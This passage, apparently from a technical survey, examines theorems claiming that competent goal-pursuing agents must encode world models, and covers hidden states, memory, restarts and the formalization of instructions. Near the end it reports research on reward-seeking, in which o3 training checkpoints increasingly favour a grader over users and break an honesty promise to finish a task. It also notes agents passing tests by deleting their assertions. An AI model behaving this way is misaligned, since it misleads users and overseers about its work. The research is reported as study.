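However, size does weaken the evidence for the theorem's premise, because nobody can check an agent's failure rate on 5 × 10¹⁵ goals one at a time. A tester would have to draw a sample, which can establish average performance but not performance on every goal. Nayebi's theorem for average performance does not fill this gap, because it averages over all combinations of state, action and next state with equal weight, and in a large environment nearly all of these combinations have a probability close to zero.

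This makes the theorem uninformative for large environments. The probabilities of all the possible next states add up to one, so with a million states the average transition probability is one in a million. An agent that always chooses "rarely" and then acts at random until it has made all its tries knows nothing about its environment. But "rarely" is the right answer for almost every combination, so the agent's average failure rate is at most about two in a million. A table that gives every transition a probability of zero also satisfies the theorem's conclusion, because its average error is one in a million, far below the theorem's bound, which includes a term of order 1/n.

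A tester could avoid this by sampling next states that actually occur, because the agent that always chooses "rarely" would then often be wrong. This agrees with Nayebi's view that tasks can only force an agent to make the distinctions they test. The choice of tasks also matters more as the environment grows, because a uniform sample consists almost entirely of transitions that never happen.

### Why merging states is risky

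A coarser description reduces the number of states. Khetarpal and colleagues mention partial models that predict only some features of the state, as well as ones that cover only some actions. For instance, a coding agent's model could cover every command but predict only whether the tests pass. Leaving out actions doesn't change the remaining transitions, but leaving out features merges states that differ only in those features. This can break the Markov property, the assumption that the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

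Suppose the sticky door is sometimes locked. A locked door never opens, and an unlocked one opens on 60% of pushes. The lock does not change during the task, the agent cannot see it, and the door is locked on half of all occasions. If we merge the two cases into one state called "closed", the first push succeeds 30% of the time. But a failed push makes it more likely that the door is locked:

P(unlocked after one failure) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29.

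The second push then succeeds only about 17% of the time. Both pushes start from the same merged state, but their probabilities of success differ because the outcome also depends on what happened earlier.

This badly distorts the outsider's estimate. Half of the time the door is locked and all 25 tries fail; the rest of the time, about 15 succeed. "At most zero successes" is therefore very slightly more likely than "more than zero", so a perfect agent chooses "rarely" at every threshold. The outsider's estimate is then 0, although the first push succeeds 30% of the time. If the door is locked 40% of the time instead, the agent switches at a threshold of 13 and the estimate rises to 0.52, although the true chance for the first push rises only to 0.36.

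If the agent can see the lock but the outsider treats the two cases as one, the outsider's estimate is 0 on some occasions and about 0.6 on others. Nayebi describes the corresponding difficulty for agents that cannot see the full state, whose chances of success become mixtures over the possible hidden states.

Merging states is safe provided that, for every action, all the states in a merged group have the same chance of leading to each of the other groups. Doors of different colours meet this condition if colour does not affect how they open. For a coding agent, "the tests fail" almost certainly does not meet it, because a missing semicolon and a fundamental design error need very different repairs and have very different chances of success. A short list of states that people find natural will usually have this problem.

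### How much a network could hold

If merging is unsafe, a network would have to encode a very large environment, and it might not have the capacity. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much a policy reveals about its environment in a simpler setting. Their agent maximizes a single reward function over states instead of pursuing many goals. It sees the full state, has no memory and follows the best possible policy. Harwood and colleagues represent the outsider's initial ignorance of the environment as a uniform distribution over all possible tables of transition probabilities.

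There are |A|^|S| such policies, one for each way of assigning an action to every state. Harwood and colleagues first prove that two policies tie for best only in a set of environments with probability zero. They then take any two policies and swap the effects of the actions on which the policies differ. This turns every environment in which one policy is best into an environment in which the other is best, without changing the total volume. Every policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities to one part in |A|^|S|, which amounts to

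|S| × log₂|A| bits.

The result holds for any non-constant reward function, and for discounted, finite-horizon and long-run average rewards. For 20 states and 5 actions, it gives about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the best policy for one reward reveals only a small part of them. The 2025 theorem recovers the rest by requiring the agent to be competent at many goals.

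For a million states and 100 actions, the formula gives 6.6 million bits, or less than a megabyte. A network with 2 billion parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 32 billion bits, so the policy would fit easily. But the number of states doubles with every extra file in the folder. With 33 files, the formula gives 57 billion bits, which is too many. A full table of transitions reaches the limit with fewer files, because if each action can lead to five unrelated states, just listing the possible outcomes for 22 files takes more than 32 billion bits.

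Language-model agents of moderate size work with some success on ordinary computers, which have many thousands of files, partly because the agents do not need to be optimal. If environments are drawn uniformly at random, a typical action in a million-state environment can lead almost anywhere, so all actions have nearly the same effect. Suppose half of the states have a reward close to one and the rest have a reward close to zero. A random policy earns about 0.5 per step, and choosing the best of 100 actions in every state raises this only to about 0.501. An agent that is allowed to fall 1% short of optimal could therefore ignore all 6.6 million bits. Harwood and colleagues leave slightly suboptimal policies to future work.

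The other reason is that real environments have regularities, which the uniform distribution excludes. Under that distribution, what an action does in one state gives no information about what it does in any other. Harwood and colleagues also prove that |S| × log₂|A| is an upper limit for any continuous distribution over environments, and that the policy reaches it if relabelling the actions, separately in each state, leaves the distribution unchanged. A real command line does not meet that condition, because the command that deletes a file does so whatever other files exist. If the only unknown were which of 100 commands to use, and the answer were the same in every state, the best policy would carry 6.6 bits instead of 6.6 million.

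The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has to store, and a large state space alone does not show that a language model lacks a model of its environment. In the extreme case of a sliding window, Zekri and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions between windows, compared with about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. No network could store these transitions one by one, but the rule for adding a token and dropping the oldest generates them all.

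## What survives when the agent cannot see the whole state

The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, and few language-model agents do. A coding agent sees the output of its commands but not everything on the machine. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose calls to an online service keep timing out. The agent has to infer whether the service has shut down permanently or is only limiting requests.

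Hidden facts like this break the original proof in two places. First, the proof relies on an agent that can always return to a given state for another try and that chooses each move based on its current state. An agent that cannot tell which state it is in cannot choose moves this way. Second, the mixing of hidden states that Nayebi describes reduced the outsider's estimate to 0 for the door with the hidden lock. Environments that work differently underneath can also call for the same choices at every goal up to a given depth.

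Several newer theorems cover hidden states. They differ mainly in whether the agent's goals refer to the true state or to what the agent observes, and this determines what an outsider can recover.

### Agents that choose at random

Before hiding the state, Cifuentes drops the assumption that the agent is deterministic. This matters for language models, which usually draw their tokens at random. The new theorem requires δ to be below ½, which rules out the agent that tosses a coin on every diagnostic goal. An agent that meets this requirement may still randomize, but not freely. If the likelier branch has a chance F of success, the agent must choose it with probability at least

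((2 − δ)F − 1) / (2F − 1).

This exceeds one half once F is above 1/(2(1 − δ)), which is 0.625 for δ = 0.2. The outsider therefore looks at which branch the agent favours, and records the last threshold at which it favours "often". With m tries, which make a goal of depth 2m + 1, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the error bound is about 0.19 with 25 tries, roughly twice the bound for a deterministic agent, and falls to 0.08 with 100 tries. The bound is again loose. With 25 tries, the agent has to favour "often" at thresholds up to 6 and "rarely" from 8 onwards, so the estimate is either 0.24 or 0.28, at most 0.06 from the true value.

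In practice, the outsider now needs to know the probability of each choice, which a single answer does not reveal. If a language model acts immediately, a developer can read this probability from the token probabilities. If the model reasons in writing first, many texts can lead to the same action, so the developer has to run it repeatedly and count how often it makes each choice. At a threshold of 6, the agent in the example only has to choose "often" 59% of the time. Distinguishing 59% from 50% takes more than a hundred runs.

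A developer can avoid this by always taking the most probable token, which makes the policy deterministic. This also makes it possible to use the two-sequence goals, which Cifuentes's theorem covers only for deterministic policies. In these goals, the agent chooses between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. With s fixed, the value of r at which the agent switches to failures places ln(1 − P)/ln P between two neighbouring fractions r/s. With P = 0.3 and s = 25, the agent should aim for the successes up to r = 7 and for the failures from r = 8, which places P between 0.29 and 0.31. An agent with δ = 0.2 must make the same choices, because the better option is at least 1.6 times as likely at every r.

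However, these goals are very hard to achieve. At r = 7, the best possible agent succeeds about once in 4,600 attempts. A tester could see which option the agent chooses but would struggle to measure its failure rate by counting successes.

### Why moving at random is good enough

Cifuentes next hides the state from the agent but lets the goals refer to it. Suppose someone sometimes locks or unlocks the sticky door, and the agent cannot see the lock. A goal can still require 25 pushes of the unlocked door, with at most k of them successful. Only pushes made while the door is unlocked count, whether or not the agent can tell.

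The proof uses a policy that needs no observations. It takes the first action, a or b, and then chooses every later action at random. In a finite communicating environment, an agent moving at random will, with probability one, reach the unlocked door and push it repeatedly. Each push succeeds with probability P, so the number of successes in the first 25 follows the same binomial distribution as before. An agent that saw the whole state could do no better, so random movement is optimal after the first action. The first action therefore gives the same inequality as in a fully observed environment, and the error bound for randomized agents applies unchanged. The outsider's estimate is now close to 0.6, the true rate for an unlocked door.

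Cifuentes uses random movement because an agent that follows a fixed rule can get stuck. If two rooms look the same but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, an agent that always makes the same move in both will never leave one of them. An agent that moves at random will eventually leave either room.

The result is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because an agent can achieve such a goal without ever knowing that it has. The agent only has to work out which branch is likelier, and it needs no skill after the first move, so it can be competent at these goals without being able to navigate its environment.

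Random movement is good enough only because the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes suggests that the result could be false if the agent also had to be quick. A deadline can distort the outsider's estimate. Suppose, for example, that the agent has 100 steps. Each successful push takes ten steps, because the agent has to walk back, and each failed push takes one. With 25 pushes, more than 8 successes would then take too long. If the door opens on 60% of pushes, a perfect agent switches to "rarely" at a threshold of 8, and the outsider's estimate is 0.32.

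This happens even if the agent sees the full state, but then an outsider who knew how long each result takes could correct for it. When the state is hidden, the time between tries also depends on how well the agent can work out its current state, and the outsider does not know how well it can do that. Language-model agents always face limits on steps and text. Random commands are also a poor strategy on a real computer because one would eventually delete something important.

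The result fails entirely for some goals about observations. If every state looks the same to the agent, its observations never vary, so the best policy for a goal about them is the same whatever P is. An outsider can then learn nothing about P from the agent's choices. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an outsider could recover in less extreme cases.

Language-model agents often have goals about the true state. "Fix the bug" refers to the program, and success may depend on tests that the agent never sees. It is less clear whether any agent could be competent at diagnostic goals about things it cannot observe, because it would have to know the odds of events whose results it never sees. A language model may have read about some of these events, but it cannot learn from reading how one particular company's hidden systems behave.

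### Bets on future observations

Nayebi instead defines everything in terms of what the agent can observe. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as success. For a coding agent, one test might be to run the program twice and see it finish without errors both times. Given the history so far, each test has a probability of success. The predictive state is the list of these probabilities for a chosen family of tests. If the family is rich enough, this list contains everything the agent needs to make its decisions.

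Each test becomes a bet in which the agent sees the history and the test, then answers yes or no. The environment then carries out the listed actions, and the agent wins if its answer was right. The answer doesn't affect what happens, so the bet is very similar to a plain prediction question.

Nayebi measures performance by regret, which is the failure rate δ under another name, but only its average, δ̄, has to be small. If p is a distance g from one half and the agent gives the wrong answer with probability w, its regret is

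w × 4g / (1 + 2g).

When p = 0.8, an agent that always gives the less likely answer loses 75% of the best possible chance of success. When p = 0.5, both answers are equally good. Low regret therefore shows that an agent rarely gives the less likely answer to bets with a clear favourite, but shows little about its answers to other bets (Nayebi, Theorem 2). For example, suppose the average regret is 0.05 and half of all bets have a favourite with a probability of at least 75%. On those bets, the agent gives the less likely answer at most 15% of the time on average.

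The bets must include some where "yes" is clearly right and some where "no" is. Otherwise an agent could do well by always giving the same answer, as the constant regulator does in the good regulator theorem.

Theorem 2 establishes only that the agent usually knows which outcome is likelier. Nayebi's Proposition 1 proves that single bets cannot establish more, even for a perfect agent. The proof uses an environment that is in one of two hidden conditions. The agent will see 0 at every later step in the first condition, which has probability r, and 1 at every later step in the second. Its actions have no effect on what it sees. If r is above one half, the right answer to any bet is "yes" when an unbroken run of 0s would count as success, and "no" otherwise. So a perfect agent gives the same answers whether r is 0.51 or 0.99.

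In the original procedure, the outsider avoided this limit by asking about many tries and varying the number of successes. That requires the same situation to recur, but a particular history may occur only once. Nayebi instead has the agent choose between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket, and varies the ticket's known chance of winning. With K = 10 tickets, the chances are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If p is 0.62, a perfect agent prefers the test to the six tickets with chances below 62%, so the outsider estimates p as 6/10. For a randomized agent, the outsider averages the probabilities of choosing the test across the tickets.

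According to Theorem 3, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

The second term comes from the spacing of the tickets, since even a perfect agent's answers can leave an error of 1/(2K). The first comes from the agent's mistakes. An agent that overestimates p by a small amount d chooses wrongly only for tickets between p and p + d, and loses little on each. Its average loss over all tickets is about d²/2, so an average loss of L allows an error of about √(2L). The table gives the square root of the bound, which is a typical error.

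| Lotteries (K) | Average regret (δ̄) | Typical error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

An average regret of 2% allows errors of about 0.2 in the probability estimates, and offering more lotteries hardly helps. The 2025 theorem allows much worse performance, because repeated tries keep narrowing its estimate even when δ is large. Here, accurate estimates require very low regret. An agent that takes a probability to be 0.35 when it is 0.3 has an average regret of about 0.004 on closely spaced lotteries, which would be hard to detect from its wins and losses. The bound also applies only to the average, so a mean squared error of 0.04 is possible if the estimates are perfect on 96% of the tests and completely wrong on the other 4%.

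Lotteries expose the delusion in the two-door game, where a model is certain of a prize that it wins only half the time. A single bet causes it no regret, because both answers are equally good. But if it acts on its prediction, it prefers the door to a lottery ticket that wins 95% of the time, and its average regret over ten lotteries is about 0.15. The environment carries out the listed actions regardless of what the agent would have chosen, so these bets concern the effects of actions, not an expert's habits.

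They do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi illustrates this with two fully observed worlds. In the first, a coin toss fixes the result whatever the agent does. In the second, one of the agent's two actions reverses the toss. Each action gives a result of 1 half of the time in both worlds. But if one action has produced a 1, the other would have produced a 1 in the first world and a 0 in the second.

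Theorem 3 recovers the probability of one test at one point in the history. To simulate the environment, an outsider would also need rules for updating the predictive state after each action and observation. Nayebi's Theorem 4 recovers these rules if a small set of core tests determines all the others through linear equations. For example, with ten core tests, five actions and twenty possible observations, the outsider needs estimates for 1,010 tests at each of ten histories. Even if the histories differ enough that the matrix of their test probabilities has a smallest singular value of 1, the average regret must be below about one in 80,000. Nayebi expects Theorem 4 to suit restricted workflows that a tester can reset, and recommends Theorem 3 for open-ended settings.

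### What the agent's memory must keep apart

An agent that sees only part of its environment depends on its memory for the rest. Nayebi's Theorem 5 concerns agents whose choices depend on the past only through some memory, such as a summary. Suppose two histories end with the same observation and leave the agent with the same memory, but one side of a bet is clearly more likely to win after the first history and the other side after the second. The agent must choose in the same way after both histories, so it does badly after at least one.

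Liao and colleagues describe timeouts that illustrate this. In one history, the agent reads early on that the service limits requests, and a retry after an hour has a 90% chance of working. In the other, it reads that the service is closing, and the chance is 10%. Both histories end in a timeout, and in both the agent writes "service failed" in its notes and forgets the rest. However it then bets on a retry, its regret averaged over the two histories is at least 0.44. If such cases make up a quarter of the evaluation, its overall regret is at least 0.11. An agent with lower regret must have distinguished between the two histories.

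The theorem does not require the agent to remember everything. Two histories may share a memory if they call for the same confident bets.

A language model's context window serves as its memory. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) lists token histories as one way a world model can approximate a belief state. While the whole transcript is in the window, different histories give the model different inputs, although the network may still treat them alike. The agent permanently loses information when the transcript outgrows the window and it replaces old text with a summary. Theorem 5 suggests a practical test for this loss, in which a tester writes two transcripts that call for opposite bets, has the agent summarize both, and checks whether the summaries preserve the difference.

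A good result on this check matters only if the summary is the agent's only access to the past. An agent that can also search its old logs may do well with a poor summary. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, that the predictive success of many world models built on language models does not reflect how well they represent the history.

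Liao and colleagues find that many existing memory systems store a single conclusion for each fact, which can make an error permanent. For example, an agent that records "service failed" stops calling the service and so never learns that it works again. Their system stores several explanations, each with a probability that rises when new evidence supports it. It had the best average performance on two benchmarks, one of long conversations and one of simulated physical tasks. The stored probabilities are not a true belief state, because the probabilities of competing explanations need not add up to one. The result is evidence that storing alternative explanations helps an agent. Theorem 5 is stronger, since it rules out low regret on certain bets for any agent that does not distinguish certain histories.

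### Starting again from the same history

A decision process with hidden states (a POMDP) becomes fully observed if one treats the entire history as the state. But the history keeps growing, as text does, so the same state never recurs. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav overcome this by assuming that the environment can restart, which makes it possible to reach the same history again and try the next action many times. They prove that any agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of how observations follow from actions.

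An outsider using this method recovers something different from what Cifuentes's goals reveal. For the door that is locked on half of all occasions, Goyal and Yadav's model would contain a 30% chance that the first push works and a 17% chance that the second works after one failure, without needing to represent the lock. The two numbers no longer conflict because they apply to different histories.

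For this to work, a restart has to draw the hidden facts afresh. Restoring a saved copy of a machine does not do this, because it also restores whatever the agent could not see. If the door is locked in the saved copy, it is locked on all 25 tries. The agent cannot tell whether it is locked, so the chances are the same mixture that produced an estimate of 0. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (Jiang, 2025) makes the general point that returning to an observed history means sampling the hidden variables from the belief state. Loading their saved values is impossible in a real system, because nobody has recorded them. In a simulator, it can teach an agent to rely on information it will not have later.

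The straightforward way to sample from the belief state is to restart, repeat the same actions and discard every attempt in which the observations differ. Jiang notes that the number of restarts needed for an exact match grows exponentially with the length of the history. A history of 20 observations, each with two equally likely outcomes, takes about a million restarts on average. Goyal and Yadav show that accepting histories that lead to approximately the same belief reduces this number exponentially and adds only a small, bounded error. Suppose the belief depends only on the number of successes among the 20 observations, and the target history has 10. If the outsider accepts any history with 9, 10 or 11 successes, about half of all restarts qualify.

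This result tolerates imperfect restarts, but as Goyal and Yadav state it, the agent itself must be optimal on the goals, which no language model is likely to be. A goal that spans several restarts also requires the agent to remember how many tries it has made, so a model that begins each episode with an empty context would need an external record of that number.

### Which result suits which system

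A tester can give a language model the same transcript a thousand times and sample its choice each time, which is impossible with a person and difficult with a robot. The tester can then measure a randomized policy or offer twenty lotteries at a single point in a conversation, but resampling the model does not rerun the world that produced the transcript.

| System | What is hidden | What a tester can rerun | Most suitable result |
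|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictor | The process that produced the text | The model | None, because its output already gives the probabilities of continuations |
| Chat model with real users | What the user knows and wants | The model | Nayebi's lotteries |
| Scaffolded agent on a test machine, full state known to the tester | Files and processes that the agent has not inspected | The model and the machine | Cifuentes's goals about true states, without time limits |
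| Scaffolded agent in a simulator, hidden state unknown to the tester | The simulator's internal variables | The model and the simulator | Goyal and Yadav's restarts, if the agent is close to optimal |
| Scaffolded agent on live websites | Nearly everything behind the pages | The model | Nayebi's lotteries |
| Any agent that summarizes its past | Whatever the summary leaves out | The agent's summaries of chosen transcripts | Nayebi's theorem on memory |

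Nayebi's lotteries suit the widest range of systems because they require neither a list of hidden states nor a restart, and they tolerate uneven performance. But their guarantee depends on regret, which a tester cannot measure with real users or live websites. Regret compares how often the agent wins, which the outcomes show, with the best possible chance of winning, which depends on p. One outcome for each history is not enough to determine p. A tester can still find out which of two agents wins more bets, but not how far either is from the best possible.

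In a simulator, a tester can estimate p by running the listed actions many times from the same history. The tester can then measure regret, but has already estimated the probability that the theorem would recover, as with Lu and colleagues' certificates. If the user is simulated, any recovered predictive state also describes how the simulated user replies, and real users may reply differently.

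## Whether a written instruction is a goal in the theorems' sense

In all of these results, including those for hidden states, the agent receives a goal that every possible course of events either satisfies or fails to satisfy. People give language models instructions in ordinary language, which rarely settle every case. An instruction becomes a goal in the theorems' sense only after someone has decided exactly which courses of events satisfy it.

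### One instruction, several formulas

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "fix the failing test or, if that is hard, report it." In a similar example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must repair a faulty machine or alert an engineer. Their formula defines the repair as a fixed list of actions, each with a required outcome, and the alert as eventually being with an engineer and alerting them. The coding instruction does not specify such details.

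The simplest way to formalize "fix" is that the test eventually passes, but then a test that passes at random on 30% of runs would count as fixed after one lucky run. The user presumably wants the test to keep passing, which requires the Always operator, and the theorem's goals don't include that operator. Requiring ten passes in a row could substitute for it, but would make the goal deeper. The state also has to include the test's code, or an agent could succeed by deleting the test's assertions.

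"Hard" causes more trouble. A task is hard if attempts at it are likely to fail, and a single course of events doesn't show how likely failure was. There are at least three ways around this:

- **Either counts:** the agent succeeds if it fixes the test or reports it.
- **Three attempts first:** the agent must report the test if three attempts fail, and not before.
- **User's label:** the user marks each test as easy or hard in advance, and the agent must fix the easy ones and report the hard ones.

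Richens and colleagues choose the equivalent of "either counts". Their robot turns to the engineer when the repair is unlikely to work, because that gives it a better chance of success. Difficulty therefore affects the choice without appearing in the formula. This works less well for the coding agent, which can almost always send a report, so it could report every test immediately and be close to optimal.

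The table shows how the three versions judge the same behaviour on a test that the user considers easy.

| What the agent does | Either counts | Three attempts first | User's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the test immediately | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Fixes it on the second attempt | Success | Success | Success |
| Fails three times, then reports it | Success | Success | Failure |
| Fixes it on the fifth attempt, without a report | Success | Failure | Success |

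Other words also need interpreting. "Or" may or may not allow the agent to both fix the test and report it. "Report" could mean that the agent sends a message or that somebody reads it. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a fix next year would count.

The user also assumes that the agent won't damage anything else. In the theorem's goals, almost anything may happen between one sub-goal and the next, so an agent could break the rest of the program and still succeed. Evaluators sometimes add the missing conditions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on 201 tasks that scores side effects separately from success. The models are instructed to ask for clarification if a request is ambiguous, and any change they make before asking counts as a violation. The theorem's agent never needs to ask, because its goals are unambiguous.

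### When the agent and the evaluator read it differently

Suppose a coding agent can fix 70% of easy tests within three attempts and 90% if it keeps trying, and that no agent could do better. If it follows "three attempts first" perfectly, its failure rate is zero under its own reading of the instruction. An evaluator who uses the user's labels counts its reports as failures and measures a failure rate of 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 0.22. An agent that reports every easy test immediately has a failure rate close to zero if either outcome counts as success, and a failure rate of one under the other two readings.

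The definition of the failure rate limits how much harm a small disagreement can do. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, the two readings give different verdicts with probability at most η. If the agent has a failure rate of δ on its own reading, the evaluator measures at most

δ + (2 − δ)η / V,

where V is the best possible chance of success on the evaluator's reading. With δ = 0.05, η = 0.1 and V = 0.9, the limit is about 0.27. On a diagnostic goal, V can be as low as one half, which raises the limit to 0.44. The two-sequence goals are far more sensitive, because even the best agent may succeed only once in thousands of attempts. A disagreement on one run in a thousand can then make the measured failure rate meaningless.

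An agent that knows P exactly can still misread a diagnostic goal, and the effect on the outsider's estimate of P may be small or large. In the sticky door example with P = 0.3 and 25 tries, an agent that reads "at most k" as "fewer than k" switches one threshold late. The outsider then estimates 0.32 instead of 0.28, and the agent's worst failure rate is only about 0.05. If the agent instead confuses which first action marks which branch, it appears to choose "rarely" at k = 0, so the outsider estimates 0, and the agent's failure rate at that threshold is almost 1.

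A mismatch can also hide failure. An evaluator who checks only that the tests pass will give full marks to an agent that deleted the tests' contents.

### How well models translate English into formulas

Several research groups have tested how well language models translate English into temporal logic, which gives some idea of how often they misread instructions. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, count a translation as correct if it is true of exactly the same courses of events as the formula the user intended. They translate "visit street 5, then house 4" as eventually being at street 5 and, from that point on, eventually being at house 4. A robot that passes house 4 on its way to street 5 can still satisfy this formula by returning to house 4 afterwards. Some users would object to the robot passing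 house 4 first. Others would not have considered that possibility, so they would have no intended formula to compare the translation with.

The best models usually translate real software requirements into temporal logic correctly. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from software documents, five times each. GPT 5.2 was correct on 83% of first tries, Gemini 3 Pro on 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 75%. The models had the most trouble with requirements about permissions and exceptions. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models translated it correctly only 17% of the time on average. A typical wrong formula allowed the override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when one did. The most common error overall was leaving out part of the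 requirement.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 5,900 English statements that use placeholders such as "prop_1" instead of real events. Without worked examples, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% of them into the correct logical formula and GPT-5.5 translated 63%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English text mattered less. When Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with places that a robot had to visit or avoid, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48% correctly.

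Connecting words to the right events also seems to be the main problem in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which requires translations to use names defined in the context. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated only 8% of requirements correctly without examples and 15% with five. It often wrote valid formulas with names that were not in the context. The paper's specialized system reached 28%.

Newer models would probably do better on all these tests, but the diagnostic goals are also much more deeply nested than the test formulas. Formulas in the benchmark by Bayat and colleagues have at most nine nested temporal operators, whereas a diagnostic goal with 25 tries has about 50. But an agent can act on an instruction without translating it into a formula, and "get through the door at most 7 times in 25 tries" is easy to understand in English. Translation accuracy is therefore only indirect evidence of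 how well a model understands an instruction.

Rewording introduces further errors. Bayat and colleagues asked three language models to paraphrase each statement without changing its meaning. They reviewed the paraphrases that every tested model had mistranslated and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases. This raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points. Even the same wording can produce different formulas. When Newcomb and Ochoa compared pairs of GPT 5.2's translations of the same requirement, only 37% of the pairs had the same structure, although many of the others were logically equivalent.

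The theorem can apply even to an agent that is sensitive to wording, because the outsider needs only one wording for each diagnostic goal. If an agent chooses well when the goals follow one fixed template, the agent and template together form a policy that encodes the transition probabilities, even if the agent does badly with other wordings. But good results with the template are then weak evidence of how the agent will handle the same goals in users' own words.

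### Whether the instruction governs what the model does

A model may not act on an instruction in its prompt, even a clear one. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that instructions do steer a model's actions. The researchers gave a coding model with 32 billion parameters lists of two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, whose output reveals the next sub-task before the model writes any code for it. Descriptions generated from this output three tokens ahead matched the code that followed in more than 90% of cases. When the researchers inserted the same output into a C++ program, the model carried out that sub-task in C++ about 87% of the time.

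The researchers could also redirect the model midway through a sub-task by changing what these heads read from the task description. They propose that the model repeatedly re-reads the task and compares it with the progress visible in the text, rather than carrying a stored goal forward. This is very similar to the theorem's policy, which takes the goal and the history as inputs at every step. However, the tasks were short, and models of this size did not reliably persist when they met obstacles.

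Steering a model is not the same as getting its full effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a study that Richens also worked on, measure how far a model uses its abilities for the goal in its prompt:

goal-directedness = (model's score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

Suppose random choices would score 10, the model scores 16, full use of its abilities would score 18, and the best possible agent would score 20. The model gains 6 of the 8 points above random that its abilities allow, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. It also scores 20% below the best possible agent. The theorem's failure rate reflects only this shortfall, so it does not distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that does not use it.

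In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements had random errors of about 10%. A model would correctly rank blocks of 8 and 8.5 cm about two-thirds of the time with one measurement each, and about 91% of the time with ten each. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model estimated a block's height when that was the whole task, then used the results to simulate how tall a tower it could have built. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

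Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Neither sentence changes which towers count as tall, so the formal goal is the same. A tester would therefore have to treat such sentences as part of the agent and keep them constant. Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from early 2025, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

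Later, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for influences that the instruction does not mention. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had to navigate mazes that it could see in full. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. In mazes without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Rotating or reflecting the mazes made no significant difference, so the model was not just reacting to how they looked. It probably associates keys with progress, because keys usually matter in games.

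A developer may deliberately forbid certain goals in the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's text, and safety training teaches models to refuse others. A model that refuses a goal it could achieve has a failure rate of one on that goal, however accurate its world model is. If it refuses a diagnostic goal, it chooses neither branch, so the outsider learns nothing from the refusal. A tester can treat the system prompt as part of the agent and use only goals that the agent accepts, but this excludes many of the dangerous actions for which knowing about the agent's world model would be most useful.

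Reinforcement learning may also lead a model to pursue a high score instead of what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents about coding style. One copy's documents said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output, preferred one style and that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that served its users would follow their preference in both cases. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed little between versions.

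The same method worked on a more serious choice, where a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues stress that this tendency depends on context. It might appear in coding tasks that resemble the model's training but not in ordinary conversation.

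A reward-seeking model can still satisfy the theorem's assumptions. If it believes that the grader counts successes, it has a reason to choose the likelier branch of every diagnostic goal, and its choices then reveal the probabilities as well as any other agent's would. But its competence may depend on this belief. A failure rate measured in a test may not hold in ordinary use, where the model may believe that nobody is grading it or that the grader rewards something else.

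### Whether diagnostic goals are predictions in disguise

Even a model that understood every instruction and pursued it faithfully would still have to do well on the diagnostic goals for the theorem to apply. One can object that these are not goals, because once the first action has fixed the agent's bet, only the tries remain, and competence is mostly a matter of knowing which outcome is likelier. If so, the theorem assumes that the agent can answer many questions about P and concludes that its answers reveal P.

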